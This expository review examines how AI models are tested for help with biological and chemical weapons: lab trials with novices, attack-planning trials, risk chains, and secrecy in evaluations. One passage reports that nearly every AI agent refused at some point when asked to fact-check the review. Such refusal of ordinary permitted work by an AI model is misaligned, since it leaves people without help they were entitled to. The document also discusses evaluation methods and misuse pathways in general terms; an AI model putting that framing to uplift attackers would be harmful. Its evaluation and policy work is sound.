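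Outsiders can check much less of the reasoning when they can't see the tests. Liu and colleagues withheld the wording of their most sensitive task, and AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk ones. The risk of misuse is a good reason for hiding questions, but a weaker one for leaving out how many experts took part, how the testers counted refusals or what score would have changed the decision. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard to get developers to disclose facts like these, with advice from 23 experts in government, industry and elsewhere. OpenAI's card for Astra gives most of them for the company's own tests.

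## Do AI models help people with laboratory work, and what does that say about real risk?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who had AI models in the summer of 2025 were no more likely to finish the work than novices who had only the internet, though the AI group seemed to get further before failing. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the more capable models now in use, so how much they help novices is largely unknown. Such a trial would still measure only part of the risk, because an attacker needs more than skill.

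### How a controlled trial works

Researchers use a method from medicine, randomly assigning people to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. If people could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick AI, and their results would make it look more helpful than it is. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly when the groups are large enough, so researchers can attribute a gap in the results to the AI.

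Both groups attempt the same harmless proxy tasks. Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which group a sample came from, because they might be more generous to the group they expect to do well. Researchers can't hide the assignment from participants, who know whether they have a chatbot. Registering the main outcome in advance stops researchers from picking the most striking result afterwards.

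A fair control group has become harder to set up. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers as well as AI models, and the control group ends up with a version of the internet that most people no longer use.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology.

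The researchers set five harmless tasks that together require many of the skills needed to make a virus. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, as did five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 76% |
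| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The main result is very uncertain because so few people finished. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

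The result for regular attenders is statistically significant, but there is reason for some caution. Having AI may have affected who kept coming, so the two groups of regular attenders are no longer strictly random. Hong and colleagues also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and they tested only for an effect in AI's favour. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double the two smaller p-values in the table.

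The evidence on partial progress is more favourable to AI. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis later because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems a fair reading.

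Participants could have gotten more from the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

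The study was funded by two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Sentinel Bio and the forum each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several AI companies helped with design and operations. The finding suited the companies, but the funders had little room to influence it. An independent statistician assigned the groups, staff judged mixed batches of samples without knowing whose they were, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group.

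### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges the conclusion, which many people drew from the trial, that beginners fail because they lack practical skill. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting. That choice requires a computer and some knowledge, but no manual skill.

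The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so practical work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

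The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the others might have done, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Checking a newer model's answers is also weaker evidence than watching a beginner work with it for eight weeks. Still, the reanalysis makes the 2025 result much less reassuring about 2026 models. Reflection AI reported in November that it had begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but has not yet published results.

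### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, announced a joint study in July 2024. Los Alamos said the study would test how well GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe protocol. OpenAI stressed that the model would be able to see and speak.

In a pilot that Los Alamos published in December 2025, ten volunteers, all laboratory employees who had never done bench work, used o1 by typing. Volunteers had found an earlier version with video and voice distracting, and its instructions often referred to a red button that the equipment did not have.

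*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* compared five people who had o1 and the internet with five who had only the internet. Four people with AI finished within two attempts, compared with three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

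Los Alamos paid for the work, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help. Because such studies can take months, the researchers don't think anyone could run one for every new model. They suggest running a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then building cheaper tests around those points. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a step toward this because it identified a particular choice on which to compare old and new models.

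### Trials that stop at a written plan

In many trials, researchers have asked people to plan an attack on paper. In the best-known early one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Specialists saw no significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The RAND researchers used models from the summer of 2023 and published their results in January 2024, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

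Gupta and colleagues carried out a much larger trial for Amazon, with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned without AI, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with the model the next day. This design meant the trial could separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one.

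At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed. They found no material uplift in biology, although they rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. The model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, retested it and found that it no longer crossed the threshold.

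Amazon counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans and when they revised them. A model that helped a lot with new plans but little with existing ones would not have met this definition. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' opinions about what would have happened if someone had.

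Reflection AI's planning trial instead tested whether the company's open-weight model Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, a model they could already get. This is a sensible comparison when deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker could use K3 anyway. But it would show no difference if both models helped a lot. The trial was also small, and its results were not statistically significant.

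AI seems to help more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based problems, which is much larger than any effect in the laboratory trials. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience mattered, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants were beginners.

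### From a test score to a risk estimate

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence.

One way to see the distance is to set out what has to happen before a capable model leads to an attack.

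| Link | Question | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do? | A lot, from many tests on a computer |
| Access | Can an attacker get that help? | Some, from safeguard tests; open weights remove most obstacles |
| Skill | Can the person carry out the work? | A little, mainly from one large trial of 2025 models |
| Materials | Can they get supplies and equipment? | Little from these trials, which provided everything |
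| Intent | Does anyone capable want to do it? | Past cases, which are rare, and intelligence, which is mostly secret |
| Being stopped | Would someone notice in time? | Mostly judgement |

The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose someone determined to cause harm has a 10% chance of mastering the skills, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance of escaping notice. Their chance of success is then 1%, and a model that doubled their chance of mastering the skills would raise it to 2%. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each one could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 27.

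The simple sum also ignores how real links affect one another. A person who thinks AI has made an attack feasible may become more likely to try. But someone who questions a company's chatbot leaves a record that the company may act on, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record. Safeguards also obstruct legitimate users. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the review, nearly every model refused at some point.

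In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to measure how much a trial result should change an estimate of risk. They surveyed 60 people with expertise in biosecurity or a strong forecasting record, and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results of the 2025 trial, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists overestimated the most, predicting 40%.

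The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

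When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, the median risk estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. It makes sense that the estimate rose by less than the fivefold difference in success rates, because an outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a state's weapons programme, neither of which depends much on what novices can do. But these estimates are opinions, and their usefulness depends on whether forecasters know anything reliable about such rare events.

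Intent may be the hardest link to assess. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory. Participants thought that some large terrorist groups could probably develop biological weapons but that almost none wanted to use them, because terrorists generally want dramatic attacks that everyone can trace to them. Apocalyptic groups might want to use them, but these groups are few and small. The participants were cautiously optimistic that the threat would stay fairly low. Yet the summary also says that technical barriers seem low and that there is "no good explanation" for why such weapons have almost never been used. Without knowing why attacks are rare, we cannot be confident that AI won't make them more likely.

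### Is hands-on knowledge still the main barrier?

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that assessments of AI and biology neglect hands-on knowledge, usually called "tacit knowledge". Delicate laboratory work relies on muscle memory and on the senses, which people develop by working beside someone experienced. People can learn little of this from a model trained on text. The popularity of YouTube in the 2025 trial fits the argument, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

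The Livermore participants thought a usable weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups to build, because making a dangerous organism is only one of many problems they would have to solve. Better models could help with each problem without replacing the whole range of skills required.

Researchers at SecureBio disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different abilities. In their view, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. Many people already have these skills, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects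 in 2022 alone.

The results of the 2025 trial partly support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though they had eight weeks and everything they needed. Combining basic skills seems to be much harder than learning them one at a time.

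Technology was already weakening parts of this barrier before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson (2023) describe how information and communications technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Automation could go further because robots reduce the need for manual skill. In work by Liu and colleagues, a robot following code written by a 2025 model did its part of the work correctly. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories where robots and AI work around the clock, though its title suggests that people still have to fix problems. An attacker would need such a machine, or an account with a company that runs one, so part of the difficulty would shift from skill to access.

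Current models are unreliable at choosing the next laboratory experiment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists chose their next experiment. (LabBench is separate from LAB-Bench, the older question set.) The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents had much of the knowledge but failed to apply it. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would have lost marks.

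Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

On this evidence, the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work still limits what people can do with AI, but it is a weaker safeguard than the 2025 trial first suggested. Bad advice from the models caused some of the mistakes that looked like clumsiness, and that advice has improved. The remaining difficulty seems to lie less in individual techniques than in completing a long project and recovering when something fails. AI agents are still weak at this, but developers are trying hard to improve them because drug companies want agents that can do it.

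### Accidents

An outbreak can start by accident. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman argue that governments and researchers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents happen often, though most do limited damage. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training.

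The 2025 trial's results may raise more concern about accidents than about attacks. A novice who gets further with AI but still can't finish poses little threat as an attacker, but would have more chances to make a serious mistake if working with a dangerous organism at home. AI could also prevent some accidents by warning people or refusing to help, and no trial has yet measured which effect is larger.

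GovAI has four priorities. The first is for users of the riskiest models to prove that they meet biosafety standards, and the second is for insurers, funders and investors to take those standards into account. The third is to set rules for automated laboratories on physical containment and on when to halt an experiment. The fourth is a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI. Unlike large attacks, accidents are common enough to count, so the register could supply evidence that researchers now lack. But it would work only if people reported their mistakes, and hobbyists working outside any institution have the least reason to do so.

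## How is chemical threat potential assessed?

Companies and governments look for chemical threats with much the same methods they use for biological ones. Official plans and company policies usually name the two together, but the published results are mostly about biology. Some chemistry assessments may be secret, and others may never have been done.

### What is different about chemistry

A toxic chemical does not spread from person to person, whereas one case of an infectious disease can become more than 2,000 within ten rounds of infection if each infected person infects two others. The harm from a chemical depends on how much someone makes and releases, so an assessor has to ask whether a model would help with quantity as well as with knowledge. Chemical and biological threats do overlap, because toxins, the poisons that living things make, don't spread either, and both the chemical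 and the biological weapons treaties cover them.

Governments already control many of the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), and member states must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Someone who got excellent advice from a model would still need supplies, and trying to get them might attract attention. Tests on a computer leave this stage out, so a high score is probably even weaker evidence about real attacks in chemistry than in biology.

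Chemistry also has an international inspectorate, which biology lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories and storage sites, and in July 2023 it verified the destruction of the world's last declared chemical weapons stockpile (OPCW, 2024). An assessment that relies on such controls also depends on governments continuing to fund them. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

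### How companies treat chemistry

Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, each cover both chemical and biological weapons. When the company assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, all five of its automated evaluations were about biology. Its reported findings on chemistry come from specialists who developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3 on this scale), and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

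Three ratings are too few to settle much. Their median is 3 and their mean is 2, so the model looks either more helpful in chemistry than in biology or about equally helpful, depending on which average is used. The chemist who gave a 0 may have set a harder problem, since the specialists developed the scenarios they rated, or may have been less practised at questioning a model. Reviewers also recorded scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Such mistakes would matter a great deal in chemistry, where so much depends on the amount, but Anthropic does not report them separately for chemistry and biology.

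Under a joint threshold, if a model does well enough on virology tests to be treated as CB-1, the company's protections also apply to chemical weapons, even if nobody has measured the model's chemistry. But automated tests that cover only biology would miss a model that was mediocre at biology and unusually good at chemistry, and the company would have to rely on its few chemists to notice.

Other developers also group chemical and biological risks together. OpenAI has one category for both, and OpenAI (2026) mainly used tests of virology and laboratory protocols to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons to the same category. Researchers who study company reports do something similar. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the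 most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped to write, and that standard treats "ChemBio" as a single subject.

Public discussion sometimes omits chemistry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the same models, discusses the weapons tests under the heading "Biological Threats". Both labels are probably shorthand, since Anthropic's CB-1 protections are also meant for chemical weapons, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had assessed chemical threats.

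### Government results and public questions

In May 2024, UK AISI reported that several models had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* also combines the two subjects. Neither publication gives separate results for chemistry, so a strong result in one subject could hide a weak one in the other.

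On the American side, the joint exercises of late 2024 did not cover chemistry. Scale AI built a chemistry test with CAISI, but its questions are private.

Outsiders can inspect the chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test published in 2024. Of its 3,668 questions, 1,987 are about hacking, 1,273 about biology and only 408, or 11%, about chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions on knowledge close to what an attacker would need, then removed sensitive material before publishing.

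With 408 questions, chance variation in a score is small, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The bigger problem is that the questions have been public for more than two years, so a new model may have seen them in training. Each question also has four options, so a model would average 25% by guessing.

Question sets also don't work for specialised tools that produce molecular designs and can't answer in words. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), which cites WMDP as an example of tests that cover several risks, makes this point about biological models, and it also applies to chemical design software. An assessor would have to judge the software's designs, and such a test is harder to publish safely than a list of questions.

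### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade. In October 2024 the organisation and Morocco held a conference in Rabat that covered AI's opportunities and risks and the need for every region to share in the benefits, according to the OPCW (2025). A temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 member states then studied the subject in 2025. The European Union and the United States helped fund the group's work, and China hosted one of its meetings.

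The group published its findings in March 2026. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that making a chemical weapon has traditionally required long practical experience, precursors, specialised equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now do some of the planning, which saves time and reduces the expertise needed, but they do not remove the need for materials.

The advisers were also concerned about combining such tools with cloud laboratories, which are automated facilities that customers operate over the internet. RAND had identified 15 organisations that run them. A customer might never handle a chemical or buy equipment, so officials who monitor purchases would see only part of the activity. The OPCW group therefore expects controls inside the digital services, such as identity checks and records of customer requests, to become more important.

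The advisers borrowed some ideas from biology for companies that sell chemical planning software. Sellers could verify who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and run "red-flag" tests before release to check whether a tool would seriously help with misuse. The advisers also want the OPCW to keep a list of sellers, with particular attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The list would help officials decide whom to approach, but it would also interest people who want to misuse the tools, so there is a good case for keeping it internal.

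Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process member states' declarations or train inspectors. The group does not recommend that the OPCW test general-purpose models for the help they might give an attacker. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though the advisers think it could contribute to certification standards. In slides from April, the OPCW (2026) describes the report as a technical analysis that leaves political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

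The organisation's expertise is mainly in chemistry, so it would need different staff to do more. The advisers urged it to hire data scientists and software engineers. With them, it could test AI models for chemical threats in a way that governments competing over AI might accept, which no national institute can do. Its members would first have to agree to give it the job, and companies would have to provide their models.

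The advisers come closer to capability testing when they suggest that the OPCW use AI to look for dangerous chemicals and ways of making them that the treaty's lists do not cover. This would help inspectors prepare, and they would learn what current tools can do. But the results would themselves be hazardous, so the OPCW would have to decide how much to tell its members and the public.

### The 2022 paper and the argument over disclosure

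Researchers at a drug-discovery company had faced a similar decision a few years earlier. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins showed that people could use the company's software to cause harm.

The researchers announced the finding but did not publish the molecules. They acknowledged that this gave only partial protection, because they could erase their results but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They went public because they had worked in the field for years without thinking seriously about misuse, and they suspected that their colleagues hadn't either. A warning that reached only a few officials would not have changed how drug companies looked after their software.

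Even without technical details, a public warning tells malicious readers that an idea is feasible, which may be the most useful thing for them to know. Some chemists doubted that the finding changed much. Derek Lowe, who writes a widely read blog on drug discovery, thought that someone who wanted to cause harm would have little need for new chemicals because known ones were bad enough. If he is right, disclosing the finding did little damage, but the danger was also smaller than the headlines suggested.

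Urbina and colleagues proposed that developers offer sensitive models through a controlled online service and share code and data on request, so that the owner could see who was using them and cut off access. They did not call for an end to publication. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, better ethics training for science students, and a code of conduct for companies. They suggested following the example of The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which the OPCW had helped develop for chemists.

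Controlled access works only while the owner controls the software, and the OPCW advisers found that people can already install open-source tools on their own computers. The proposals on training and professional norms don't depend on that control, but they mainly influence people who already mean well. The advisers took a similar approach, recommending partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals to make the risks better known.

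### Is the risk smaller, or is the work secret?

Testers may have published little on chemistry because they consider the risk smaller. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological risks with catastrophic consequences, and it is easier to imagine a contagious disease killing millions than a chemical doing so. When US AISI asked for advice on chemical and biological models in 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied only about biology and urged the institute to put pandemic-level risks first. Putting those risks first is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but the centre works on health security and would probably have given much the same answer whatever it thought of chemistry.

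Chemical attacks have a smaller worst case than biological ones, but the risk isn't negligible. The 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and a similar attack would probably count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. A terrorist group might also find a chemical attack more practical because it can succeed without starting an epidemic. Biology ranks first when risks are ordered by their worst case, but it might not when they are ordered by likelihood.

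The other explanation is that governments test models for chemical threats in secret. They have good reasons to, and Biden included chemical weapons in his plans for both classified and unclassified testing. But officials also keep biological testing secret, and the public still knows much more about it. Secrecy can explain the difference only if governments guard chemical work more closely. They may, because military programmes produced much of what people know about chemical weapons, while much of the relevant biology comes from universities.

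Another, more ordinary explanation is that more people make public tests for biology than for chemistry. SecureBio and other biosecurity groups wrote many of the best-known ones, and charities concerned about pandemics help pay for this work. Chemistry seems to have no equally prominent group. This would leave a gap in the public record even if officials took chemical risks seriously and kept few secrets about them.

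The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. Secrecy is unlikely to be the only one, since developers who publish pages of biology results could presumably give an overall score for chemistry without much danger. The ratings of three chemists and a multiple-choice test from 2024 are far too little evidence to show that current models are safe in chemistry. If CAISI and UK AISI each published the number of chemical tests they had run, without the results, outsiders could at least tell whether chemical testing was being kept secret or neglected.

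## How much of the testing should be secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep secret most of their questions and the details of any weaknesses they find in a model, but not the basic facts about how they ran a test and who checked it. Hiding a whole programme also creates a diplomatic problem, because other states may suspect that it involves weapons work.

### The case for secrecy

Realistic tests need information about threats, and governments classify much of it. A test written without that information may measure the wrong thing. The public chemistry questions that Reflection AI used on its Beam model leave out anything too sensitive to publish, and the company accepts that a high score doesn't establish an ability to develop or use chemical weapons. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills, and private ones on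 tasks that correspond directly to harmful agents or close stand-ins. Meta shows less of a test the closer it gets to the real danger. Useful studies don't always need classified information, though. RAND (2024) deliberately used none in its early trial of attack planning.

Detailed results can also guide misuse. Specialists distinguish information hazards, where the details would help an attacker, from attention hazards, where a report points people towards something they might not have thought of trying. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises testers not to draw attention to models that are both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. This hazard often fades, and the Forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such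 as 12 months. That works for a chatbot but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Published questions also lose their value once models have trained on them, but a company or a non-profit can keep questions private without government classification and still publish a sample. Reed and colleagues argue that outsiders can learn a lot about a test from a single example, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary, and that publishing one gives away little.

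### What outsiders lose

A reader who can't see how a test worked may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 59% on a single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The older o1 had scored the same, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio ran both models on its harder standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The improvement came to light because SecureBio, which is independent of OpenAI, had access to the test. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

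Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts in published studies. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. None of the three company reports they studied gave an example question or explained what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

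Outsiders can also find flaws that a test's writers missed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple features such as length, without understanding any biology. A small group of cleared testers might not notice this, and a government could then restrict a harmless model or trust a bad test.

Secrecy also makes it easier to hide bad results. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases don't show that AI companies have done the same, but AI companies' commitments to publish results can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down for saying in its framework only that it "may publish" results. Governments are also tempted to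 hide bad results, which may embarrass a national champion or an agency that approved its model.

Finally, secrecy limits who can help. Many of the best microbiologists have no security clearance, and some could not get one because they are foreign citizens. American export rules cause a similar problem even for unclassified tests. As Lawfare explains, sharing certain biological information with a foreign expert in a San Francisco office can legally count as an export. Getting permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company then has to delay its release, use only American testers or risk penalties.

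### When is research on weapons peaceful?

Biden's 2024 memorandum told agencies to consider safeguards so that evaluations were "not misconstrued as offensive capability development", but it didn't suggest any. The difficulty begins with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is stricter about the equipment used to deliver biological agents than about the agents themselves.

States may not develop or keep a biological agent unless a peaceful purpose, such as protecting people from disease, justifies both the kind of agent and the amount. A laboratory may hold a dangerous organism to test a vaccine, but not to use it as a weapon. The treaty doesn't specify which kinds or amounts are acceptable. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, conclude that deciding whether defensive research complies depends largely on judging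 intent, and that how people see an enemy inevitably affects that judgement.

The treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use such agents for hostile purposes, and makes no exception for peaceful aims. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) argues that "designed" refers to the object and not to its owner's plans. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. On this reading, a state may not build a biological bomb even to learn how to defend against one.

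Article I does not mention research. Enemark thinks simulating an outbreak on a computer is lawful, even though the results might help an attacker. By the same reasoning, asking an AI model questions should be lawful too. The legal risk would rise if testers made something in a laboratory to check a model's answer, and building a delivery device would probably breach the treaty whatever the purpose.

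A lawful test can still alarm other states. Testers may train a model further to find out the most it can do, as Biden's memorandum envisaged for nuclear tests. If they did this for biology, a government laboratory could end up with a model better at weapons work than any on the market, and other governments would have to trust that nobody would use it.

### The controversy of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet-designed biological bomb. A Defense Department agency had assembled a small production plant from commercially available parts and run it with harmless microbes. The department also planned to reproduce a bacterium that Russian scientists had modified, to see whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

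American officials said all three projects were defensive, and pointed out that the copy of the bomb had no fuse. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called their reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Enemark thinks the bomb project is the most likely to have breached the treaty, the plant is questionable, and the bacterium project is the easiest to defend because it concerned a known threat. US criminal law, unlike the treaty, allows delivery systems for peaceful purposes, which may be why officials thought the bomb was legal.

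Governments said little in public, and the attacks of 11 September soon dominated the news, but some governments were worried in private. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001) reports a European official as saying that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defence. Zanders and colleagues thought the secrecy had caused more concern than the research itself. The United States had long sent other treaty members detailed yearly declarations of its biodefence work, but had left out both the bomb and the plant.

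Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), calls the wider problem a "biological security dilemma". States can't see one another's intentions, so they respond to capabilities, and one country's defensive research may prompt a rival to start its own. The Soviet Union may be an example. Ken Alibek, who defected from its weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. A defector's memoir is limited evidence of why Soviet leaders continued their programme, and they may have wanted the weapons anyway. But it does suggest that a country may not believe a rival's promise even when it is true.

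In *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research*, Steinbruner considers secret threat assessment a greater danger than terrorism, because competing programmes might create the threats they imagine. He would put all such research under public health authorities, with transparency rules. For AI testing, that would probably mean giving up the secret threat information that makes some tests realistic.

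Tucker's remedies allow more secrecy. He wants the yearly declarations to list every biodefence project, including classified ones, but omit sensitive technical details. He also wants the United States to work jointly with allies. Several agencies would review whether projects comply with the treaty, so that no agency judges its own projects.

This approach suits AI evaluations. They need no organisms or bombs, so a government would give up little by declaring which agencies run them, what they are for, whether they involve any laboratory work and who reviewed their legality. But many states' declarations are poor or missing, and Paxton and Yassif stress in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the convention has no means of monitoring or enforcement. A declaration might reassure a neutral country but would do less to reassure a hostile one.

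### Ways to disclose part of a test

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure, based on discussions among experts and its member companies.

| Who would see it | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main results, limitations and a safe example task |
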